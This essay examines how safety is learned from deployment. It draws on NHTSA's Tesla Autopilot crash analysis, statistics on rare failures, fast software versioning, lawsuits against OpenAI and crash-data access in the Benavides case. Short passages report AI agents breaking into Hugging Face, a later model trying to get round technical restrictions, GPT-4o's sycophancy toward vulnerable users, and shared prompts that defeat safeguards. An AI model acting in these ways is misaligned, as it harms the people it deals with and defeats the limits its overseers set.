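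With cars, police and news reports make up for some of the missing data, because a violent crash tends to attract attention even when a broken antenna keeps the car from reporting it. Someone still has to find out whether driver assistance was on, which is harder when the driver is dead and the car sent no data.

Investigators can estimate how many crashes one source misses by checking it against another. Suppose police records and vehicle inspections identify 50 crashes with Autopilot on, and Tesla's telemetry picked up 30 of them. That suggests telemetry catches about 60 percent, so if it recorded 90 crashes in total, the true number would be around 150. This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that appearing on one list does not make a crash more likely to appear on the other. That is doubtful here because a hard impact both sets off air bags and brings the police, so the true total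 would probably be higher than 150. NHTSA compared several sources in its Autopilot investigation and found crashes that telemetry had missed, but it did not publish the number.

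## Can a harm be traced to the system that caused it?

Once someone has noticed a crash, investigators still have to work out whether the software contributed to it. This attribution depends on whether the system was in control at the time and whether the harm would have happened without it.

A driver-assistance system can be in control during a crash without having caused it, as when a drunk driver crosses the median and hits a car that Autopilot is steering normally. It can also cause a crash that happens after it has switched off. If the software drifts towards a barrier, the driver may grab the wheel, overcorrect and hit something else several seconds later. Investigators can usually tell from the car's logs who was in control, but they have to infer what would have happened without the system.

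### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA's long Autopilot investigation is probably the most thorough public attempt to answer these questions for driver assistance. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on during or leading up to the crash.

NHTSA had much better evidence for some crashes than for others. It studied 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using video from the cars' cameras, data logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed, braking and steering around an impact. The other 510 came from Standing General Order reports over the following year. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some of them. Where they had neither, they used Tesla's list of the material it held to decide how confident to be.

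| Finding | Studied in detail | Mostly from Tesla's accounts | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost traction, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| FSD crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
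| Too little information to decide | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, bases its conclusions on 467 crashes: the frontal collisions, the losses of traction and the accidental overrides. NHTSA set aside the other 489, but not always because it had cleared Tesla's software. It had positive grounds for looking elsewhere in only 246 crashes, about a quarter of the total, because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or the crash was unrelated. The rest of those set aside include the 75 FSD crashes, presumably because the investigation was about Autopilot, and the 131 that nobody could classify.

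The sorting also kept Tesla from being unfairly blamed for some crashes. Of the 29 fatal crashes in the review, 11 fell into those same groups, and anyone who simply counted allegations would have attributed those 11 to Autopilot too.

Investigators could not classify 15 percent of the crashes they studied in detail, but only 13 percent of those they knew mostly from Tesla's accounts. This is a little puzzling, because weaker evidence should leave more cases undecided. A short written account may make a crash look clearer than video would, or some unclear cases may have been counted as "other". The mix of crashes also differed, with frontal collisions making up 32 percent of the detailed group and 13 percent of the rest. NHTSA says the two analyses led to similar conclusions, but the detailed one deserves more weight.

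### From an inattentive driver to a faulty design

Investigators can attribute nearly every Level 2 crash to the driver, who should have been watching. If they always stopped there, they could never find fault with the design. NHTSA also measured how long drivers had to react.

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed group, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long before the impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42 and for less than two seconds in 8. So the driver had at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54 percent. A car at 70 mph covers more than 150 metres in that time. Even if the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all 34 remaining crashes, the share would be 41 percent of the 143.

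NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78 percent the driver either did not steer or steered less than a second before. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, in a fatal crash. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

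Taken alone, these figures suggest that the drivers were at fault. The evidence against the design is that many of them had passed the car's own attention check. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), a summary from midway through the investigation, describes 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed records, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, yet none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of these 11 cars gave no attention warning until the final minute, and four of the nine gave none at all during the stretch of Autopilot use leading up to the crash.

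A driver can keep both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else, so people who were not supervising could pass the test. NHTSA argued that a system can still be defective when drivers misuse it, particularly if its design makes the misuse foreseeable.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems. The rivals it tested paused lane centring when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own steering off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA concluded in its 2024 summary that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

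In this comparison, NHTSA was asking whether a better design would have kept the same fallible driver's attention on the road, and no longer whether the crash would have happened in a car with no driver assistance. The agency did not estimate how many crashes a better design would have prevented. Its evidence seems good enough to justify changing the software in two million cars, but it would not show whether the design caused any particular crash.

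Tesla has consistently put responsibility on the driver. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that with the automatic steering on, "the driver is the operator of the vehicle". Tesla accepted that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, but said it was issuing the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The form's entry for the cause of the defect is "not reported".

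A day before that filing, Tesla posted a fuller defence on X and later republished it as *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024). Tesla argued that drivers are told of their responsibility, consent to it and can switch the system off at any time. It cited the Benavides crash, in which the driver was overriding Autopilot's speed limit by pressing the accelerator.

A driver can be fully responsible for a crash that a better attention check would have prevented. Tesla is right that drivers who look away from the road bear responsibility for individual crashes. But for learning from deployment, the useful causes to identify are those someone can change, and Tesla can change its software far more easily than the behavior of two million drivers.

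Tesla's fleet-wide crash rates also offer some evidence about whether a harm would have happened without Autopilot. In the last quarter of 2022, Tesla recorded one crash for every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one for every 1.40 million miles without it. These rates can't isolate Autopilot's effect, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Reuters also cites research showing that drivers often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, so the manual figures include more of the hardest driving.

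### Five seconds or thirty

Any such comparison depends on which crashes are counted as happening with the system on. In the 16 crashes into emergency and maintenance vehicles, Autopilot stopped controlling the car, on average, less than a second before the first impact. A company that counted only crashes with the system on at the moment of impact could miss many that were clearly attributable to the system.

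Tesla's five-second window, which Tesla called conservative in its 2020 impact report, avoids this error. Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised it in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) for being shorter than the 30 seconds in the Standing General Order. Many crashes that follow a last-moment takeover would still fall within five seconds. The 30-second window matters more for crashes that develop slowly, such as when a driver does not realise that the assisted steering is off.

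The 30-second window has the opposite weakness, because it can include crashes that Autopilot did not cause. A car at 70 mph covers more than half a mile in that time, so a driver could switch Autopilot off, leave the highway and hit a parked car entirely through their own fault, and the crash might still be reportable. A wide window is sensible for an early-warning system, where missing a defect is worse than checking an unrelated crash, but a crash inside the window was not necessarily caused by Autopilot.

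The choice of window affects both sides of a comparison, because a crash left out of the Autopilot total may be counted in the manual one. In an invented example, a fleet drives 100 million miles with the system on and 100 million with it off. There are 20 crashes while it is on, 5 within five seconds after it switches off, 10 between five and thirty seconds after, and 50 in the rest of the manual driving. A five-second window gives 25 Autopilot crashes and 60 manual ones, so manual driving looks 2.4 times as dangerous. A thirty-second window applied to the same crashes gives 35 and 50, and the ratio falls to 1.4.

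Good records make the cut-off less important. During the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla when the system had switched on or off in the 30 seconds before each crash, and what the driver had done that might have overridden it. It also asked whether automatic braking had activated and when the driver had last received an attention warning. With these answers, an investigator can reconstruct the sequence of events and judge each crash individually.

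### When the harm runs through a conversation

AI companies face the same two questions, and courts are starting to ask them. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, the state accuses the company of aiding mass shooters, encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicting children. In September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, as Perry (2026) reports in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

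On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Private plaintiffs had filed more than 20 suits by June, and dozens by October. Families of people who died by suicide filed some of them, and others concern users who suffered delusions. In seven suits filed in California in November 2025, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)).

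In these cases investigators can fairly easily establish what the system did, because a full transcript records every word the model produced, a better record than most car crashes leave. It is much harder to establish what would have happened without the system. When a car fails to brake, the crash follows within seconds, but a conversation can harm someone only through that person's own choices, often over weeks, while family, illness, money and other websites also influence them. The transcript stops when the user closes the app, so investigators need medical records and testimony from people who knew the user to find out what happened next.

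Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already in danger may talk to a chatbot more, and about darker things. We would expect to find long and disturbing transcripts whether ChatGPT harmed these people, had no effect on them or even helped some of them for a while.

NPR reports that OpenAI has called the cases over suicide and delusion heartbreaking and says it is working with mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. In October, OpenAI said that no system can be perfect and listed its safeguards, including parental controls and break reminders. Florida's suit also concerns two shootings. According to the radio station WZID, OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen to seek real-world support. Google made a similar defence in a suit over its Gemini chatbot, saying the chatbot had referred a man to a crisis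 hotline many times before he died.

These replies are relevant, but the Autopilot investigation suggests they aren't decisive. Drivers met the requirements of Tesla's safeguard by keeping their hands on the wheel, and still crashed. Likewise, a chatbot can offer a hotline number whenever its rules require one while the rest of what it says draws the person further in. Investigators would need to know whether the warnings changed what people did.

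NHTSA's method could help here. The agency sorted hundreds of Autopilot crashes by the same rules and looked for a pattern, rather than trying to prove that the design caused each death. An investigator could do the same with conversations, measuring how long signs of danger were visible before the harm and how the model responded during that time. If the signs were often visible for days and the model kept agreeing with the user, it would be reasonable to blame the model's design for handling foreseeable users badly.

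A fair test would also need conversations that ended well, because the ones that appear in lawsuits tend to be those that ended badly. The states may get some of the records needed for such a test. In June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for material on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

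The states could win without settling any of this. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the eight states that sued in October rely on consumer protection law. A state can generally win a deception claim by showing that a company misled the public about its product. Florida has added claims of negligence and product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), and causation matters more for those claims. A verdict that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's safety would be little evidence of how many people ChatGPT had harmed.

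### How much did the model add?

A user who deliberately misuses a model already intends harm, so the question is how much the model helped beyond the other tools available. Researchers often call this extra help uplift. OpenAI appealed to this idea after the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan. The company said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

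Checking whether the information was already public is a reasonable test, and for a simple question the model may well have added almost nothing. But the test is not enough on its own, because a model can also gather scattered facts, fit them to one person's circumstances and answer follow-up questions. To judge how much this helped, investigators would need the whole conversation and ideally the person's search history.

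A rough formula for the help a model adds is:

help added = success rate with the model − success rate with other tools

Suppose 1,000 people attempt some harmful task (the numbers are again invented). With search engines and books, 100 of them would succeed. If they also had a model, 120 would. The model accounts for 20 of the 120 successes, so if nothing else distinguishes the cases, there is a one in six chance that any given success depended on the model.

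This is a problem in court because the plaintiff in a US civil case usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. At one chance in six, all 120 cases would fail, even though the model caused 20 of them. The model would have to double the number of successes before the odds in a typical case reached even. The same arithmetic applies to suicide and delusion. A small increase in risk across hundreds of millions of users could mean many deaths, but families could prove that the model was the cause in hardly any of them.

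For some dangerous tasks, developers can measure a model's uplift before release by giving volunteers a harmless substitute task and letting a random half of them use the model, but nobody could ethically run such an experiment to test whether a model contributes to suicide.

Much of the dispute is about what to compare the model with. OpenAI compares ChatGPT with the open internet. The states are in effect comparing it with a safer chatbot, which might have recognised what the user was planning and refused to continue. NHTSA made a similar comparison when it measured Autopilot against its rivals. This kind of comparison is usually more useful to a developer that wants to fix its product, because it identifies something to change. The comparison with the internet is better for deciding whether releasing the model made the world more dangerous.

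### When the system acts for itself

Harms caused by agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on computers, are probably the easiest to trace of those discussed here. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, their commands did the harm directly, without a user having to read advice and decide to act on it. In a case like this, the developer can see each command in order in its logs, and the victim's servers keep a separate record of what they received.

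It can still be hard to say why an agent did something. The cause might be its instructions, a permission somebody set wrongly or a behavior it learned in training, and each needs a different fix. AI developers have an advantage over carmakers here because they can run the same model from the same starting point hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, while nobody can rerun a fatal crash with the same driver. Developers can also replay a conversation this way, but that shows only what the model would have said, not what the person would have done.

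A replay works only if the developer has kept everything that shaped the model's behaviour. For an agent, that means the exact version of the model, its instructions, the commands it ran and the responses it received. For a chatbot, it also means whatever the system had stored about the user. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) notes that ChatGPT has had a memory feature since 2024 that draws on past conversations and is on by default. A transcript of the last conversation could therefore leave out much of what produced the final replies.

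OpenAI holds most of these records for its own models. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. With an open-weight model, the developer may have no logs, and investigators would depend on the victim's records and any kept by the person running the model.

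Florida's complaint alleges some harms that cannot be traced to a particular conversation, such as ChatGPT causing users to lose critical thinking skills. Researchers could only compare groups of similar people who use chatbots more and less, preferably after assigning the use at random. Even a clear result would not identify which users had lost these skills.

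## How long must a system stay unchanged before its record means anything?

A developer can learn what to repair by tracing a crash to its cause. To learn whether the repaired system is safe enough, the developer has to count failures over a long period of use, and if it replaces the software during that time, the count covers two different systems. This hardly matters for failures that happen every day, but it is a serious problem for deaths, because they are rare and take much longer to count.

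### What a clean record can show

Suppose a car completes 1,000 trips without a crash. Its true crash rate might be zero, but it might also be one in 2,000 trips, since a car that bad would get through 1,000 trips unharmed more often than not. Statisticians therefore look for the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record. If the chance of a crash on each trip is p, the chance of completing n trips without one is (1 − p)^n. They usually set the limit where a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

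(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trips without a crash, we can be 95 percent confident that its crash rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 trips without a crash, and it falls to 3 in 10,000 after 10,000. A single crash in n trips raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

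Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule works only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects when a study reports none. A carmaker whose telemetry misses crashes has the same problem, because it counts some miles as crash-free when they weren't.

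In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

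Real cars do have failures, and then the distances grow much longer:

| Miles needed to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20 percent, if it matches the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
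| That the rate is 20 percent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes that the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars were only 5 percent better than people, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Safer systems need longer records because they fail less often.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release, and they recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Their conclusion gives iterative deployment some support, because if no test fleet is large enough, most of the evidence will have to come from customers' cars.

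### A new version every few weeks

Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla's customers were driving about 28.8 million miles a day with FSD in May. But Tesla changes the software often. Tessie, a service that tracks Tesla's updates, dates FSD v14.3.3 to 17 May (*Version 2026.14.6.6*, 2026) and v14.3.4 to 15 June, 29 days later (*Version 2026.14.6.11*, 2026).

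If every car had switched to v14.3.3 on its first day, that version would have covered about 835 million miles before its replacement arrived, passing the 275 million mark in ten days. But a clean record would be unlikely over that distance, because the national average rate would bring about nine deaths. A count of nine is consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than half the average to almost double it. To measure the rate to within 20 percent, Tesla would have to leave the software unchanged for about ten months.

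Faster growth in mileage helps only somewhat. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), a post from a seller of Tesla accessories, reports that customers drove a billion FSD miles in 24 days in August 2026. At that pace, the ten months would shrink to seven.

These estimates are also on the high side, because cars do not all update at once. Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026) shows that in mid-August Tesla was still sending out v14.2.2.5, two months after v14.3.4 appeared. If v14.3.3 accounted for only a third of the miles, it would have covered about 280 million, with three deaths expected at the national average rate. That average is a rough benchmark for FSD, since a person supervises the software and customers use it mostly on highways.

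The rate of less severe crashes is much easier to measure. In *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, Drive Tesla Canada reports Tesla's count of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. At that rate, a version that covered 835 million miles would have about 157 major collisions, enough to measure its collision rate to within 16 percent. But a difference of less than 20 to 25 percent between that version and the next could easily be chance.

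### An investigator and a moving system

NHTSA has run into this problem in its investigation of FSD in glare and fog. Since the agency opened the case in October 2024, Tesla has released versions 13 and 14 to customers, with smaller updates in between. Some of the changes were major. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reports that for v14.3, Tesla rewrote the software that runs its neural network on the car's computer and said that FSD now reacted 20 percent faster.

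In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA defined the system under investigation as all versions of FSD. It asked which version and firmware each car was running when it crashed, and whether the car had two particular updates meant to help with poor visibility. It also asked what role the cameras and other sensors had played in each version since 2020. Finally, it requested details of any relevant change Tesla might release in the next 120 days, so that its information would not quickly go out of date.

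NHTSA also asked Tesla about "regressions", the term software engineers use for changes that worsen something that used to work. The agency had found that Tesla often used the word as a metric in internal documents, and asked how Tesla defined it, whether the definition had changed and how versions compared. Any change in the definition matters because a company could record fewer regressions by counting them differently.

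NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by software version. Even with full answers, it would know which version each car was running when it crashed, but not how far cars had driven on that version. It could estimate the distance from release dates, but only roughly, because rollouts are staggered. The public knows even less, because Tesla redacts the software version from its crash reports.

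### The case for pooling versions

A developer can reply that not every version needs a new record. Most updates leave most of the system unchanged, and engineers make them to improve it. If these updates usually succeed, a record that combines all the versions includes the older, worse ones and so overstates the current danger. On this view, combining versions is cautious, and starting a new record at each update discards good evidence.

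The argument is sound, but a bad update shows up slowly in a pooled record. Suppose a fleet has had 18 serious crashes in 900 million miles, or one every 50 million, and a new version doubles the rate. After another 50 million miles, the new version would be expected to have caused two crashes instead of one. The pooled rate would then be one crash every 47.5 million miles, a change too small to notice.

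Tesla's own figures show how long an important doubt about safety can last. *Article 39*, its safety dashboard for European regulators, compares North American cars with the Hardware 4 computer in January to October of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Major collisions per mile fell by 40 to 43 percent on each of three types of non-highway road, but the fall was statistically clear only on busier city streets. On highways the rate rose by 17 percent, from 29 collisions in 288 million miles to 142 in 1.2 billion.

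The highway figures are consistent with anything from a 21 percent fall to a 75 percent rise. Tesla fairly points out that the increase is not statistically significant and that manual driving also showed a small increase. But customers use FSD most on highways, and after well over a billion miles the company still could not say whether FSD had become safer there.

Pooling can also hide sharp changes within a year. On minor local roads, Tesla recorded 4 major collisions in 17 million miles in the first quarter of 2025 and 15 in 13 million miles that October, nearly five times the rate. The annual figure of 49 collisions in 82 million miles doesn't show this increase. A new version or the season may have caused it, but a few large jumps will also happen by chance with so many roads and quarters to compare. Readers can't check whether a new version was responsible because Tesla's quarterly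 counts don't separate crashes by version.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offers the best evidence for pooling. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the results don't depend on a supervising driver. On 24 September 2026, Waymo announced figures covering all 271.3 million of its driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area through the end of June.

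Waymo compares the crashes it reports under the Standing General Order with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. It weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved. Because people often don't report minor injuries to the police, it raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. The reductions below are Waymo's, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

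| Result of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Waymo groups its software releases, arguing that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. It notes that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers. Waymo's most recent miles also carry the most weight because its fleet has grown so quickly.

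The size of the effect makes this defence fairly convincing. A new release would have to be more than five times as dangerous as Waymo's average to match the human injury rate. Some evidence also suggests that the updates have been improvements. An older example on Waymo's site lists 34 air bag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which leaves about 46 crashes in the 200 million miles since. The rate has roughly halved, though changes in Waymo's methods or its mix of cities may explain part of the fall.

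Waymo's method still depends on its releases being similar enough to share a record, and on its internal checks catching a bad one before launch. The company says the pooled comparison measures its overall effect on safety, and that it approves each new release through a separate process. In July it was also preparing to carry passengers in four more cities and had begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. The old record is weaker evidence about the new cities and vehicle. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a related limit, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped.

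If Waymo divided its record, some parts could be too small to show an improvement over human drivers. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it has had none in either city. By the rule of three, 67 million miles without a serious crash in Los Angeles put the rate below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. Atlanta's 8.6 million miles are consistent with a rate as high as 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it has not yet driven far enough.

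Tesla's pooled comparison with human drivers deserves less weight. Tesla says cars using FSD have seven times fewer collisions than the US average, but that average describes cars more than 12 years old. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismisses the company's headline claims as marketing. On its European dashboard, Tesla uses a better baseline, its own newer cars driven manually, but acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic, weather or time of day.

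### AI models that do not stay put

AI companies replace their models about as often as Tesla updates FSD. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

Pooling records across versions is harder to defend for frontier AI than for Waymo. A new model may have different training and new abilities, and people soon give it tasks they would not have given the last one. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped at technical restrictions that a later one tried to get round. A long clean record from the earlier models would have been misleading about how the later one treated those restrictions.

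A product can also change while its name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the June version was less inclined to follow instructions to reason step by step. Businesses that build on a model can often keep a dated version until the company withdraws it, but people who use ChatGPT generally can't.

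GPT-4o shows how briefly a model can stay in use. OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and, by its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. One update in April 2025 made the model so flattering that OpenAI began rolling back the update after three days. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The seven California lawsuits about GPT-4o had been filed only three months earlier.

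### Plenty of trials, few results

AI companies have one large advantage over carmakers. More than a billion people use AI, so even a short-lived model gets a great deal of use. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and its developer wants to show that some failure happens less than once in a million. By the rule of three, the developer needs three million conversations without that failure, which takes less than five minutes. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three days.

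The n in the formula counts only conversations that somebody has checked. A wrong medical answer can be harder to notice than a car crash because it may look just like a right one. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, that would be 300,000 failures daily.

Software can check far more conversations than people can, but it makes mistakes. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers will have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure.

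Some harms also appear only after the model has been replaced. If a model encourages a delusion that takes three months to do visible harm, and the developer replaces the model after seven weeks, the first clear evidence will be about a model that most people no longer use. The developer can still learn from that evidence if the new model has the same fault.

Misuse creates a different problem because it can break the rule of three's assumption that future use will resemble past use. Someone who finds a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards can share it with thousands of others the same day. A failure that had never occurred in a billion conversations would then become common.

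Developers can make up for part of the shortage by forecasting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a set of test prompts was to produce a particular bad response, even when the chance was tiny. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they tried more prompts. They used this pattern to predict how a model would behave over up to 1,000 times more queries than they had tested. Hydrologists do something similar when they use a few decades of river levels to estimate the worst flood in a century.

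This kind of forecast suits models that last only weeks, because a developer can make it before release and repeat it for each version. But the developer has to name the bad behaviour in advance, and the test prompts have to resemble what people will really ask. Tesla's dashboard uses emergency braking as a stand-in for crashes, which depends on a comparable assumption. FSD triggers automatic emergency braking 74 to 84 percent less often than manual driving does. That is encouraging only if the braking system still detects the hazards that FSD misses, and glare could prevent both from detecting the same hazard.

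## Who holds a car's crash data, and what can outsiders obtain?

Most of the evidence about the safety of Tesla's software comes from Tesla, and outsiders can check it only if they can obtain the underlying records. After a serious crash, those records are usually in the car's event data recorder, in the computer that runs Autopilot, and on Tesla's servers.

| Where the data are | What they show | Who can get them |
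|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and seat-belt use in the last seconds | The owner, anyone with the owner's consent or a court order, and federal investigators |
| Autopilot computer | Video, what the software detected, and whether it was steering | Whoever has the wreck, if they can decode the memory |
| Tesla's servers | Whatever the car sent after the crash | Tesla, and anyone with the legal power to demand it |

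The event data recorder is the easiest to read. Federal rules don't require carmakers to fit one, but they specify what any fitted recorder must store. The required record has traditionally covered the five seconds before impact, and in December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds for later models. Carmakers must also make sure that people can buy a tool to read the recorder. Tesla's tool consists of cables and software that turns the file into a report, so a police force or an insurer's engineer can read the data without Tesla's help.

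Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the recorder's data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need consent or a court order, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations and research that does not identify the owner. The main weakness is that the federal list of required data omits whether driver assistance was on.

The data on the Autopilot computer can settle that question, but no comparable tool exists for reading it. Police can seize the computer, and someone suing Tesla can ask a court for access. They then need a specialist to copy the memory chip and interpret its contents.

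Only Tesla can look up what is on its servers. NHTSA can send the company broad formal requests for information. In its investigation of traffic violations, NHTSA defined the system in question to include all the hardware, software and data that support FSD. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates selected accidents but cannot order recalls, can issue a subpoena. Litigants can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant evidence. Owners can request some of their personal data under privacy laws such as California's.

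Federal investigators can sometimes tell the public clearly what happened in a crash. After a Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. But the board investigates only a small share of crashes.

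Researchers and the public have no direct right to any of these data. They depend on what agencies publish, what comes out at trial, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. FOIA doesn't apply to Tesla's own records, so it helps only once Tesla has given the data to the government.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, with Autopilot on. On a two-lane road in Key Largo, he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. At about 62 mph, the car ran a stop sign at the T-junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

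McGee had misused the system. Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, and he was pressing the accelerator to exceed the 45 mph limit. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for ignoring its attention warnings, including once on that drive. Each time, he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive.

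Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its video, sensor readings and event recorder data into one file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla. An automatic reply confirmed that the file had arrived, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. Teslas do this routinely, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Washington Post* investigation, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

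David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. Riso testified that the lawyer told him to write a letter instead, and told him what to put in it. Tesla responded with the owner's manual, call logs and other data from the car's entertainment system, but not the snapshot, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, a highly critical account based on the trial transcripts.

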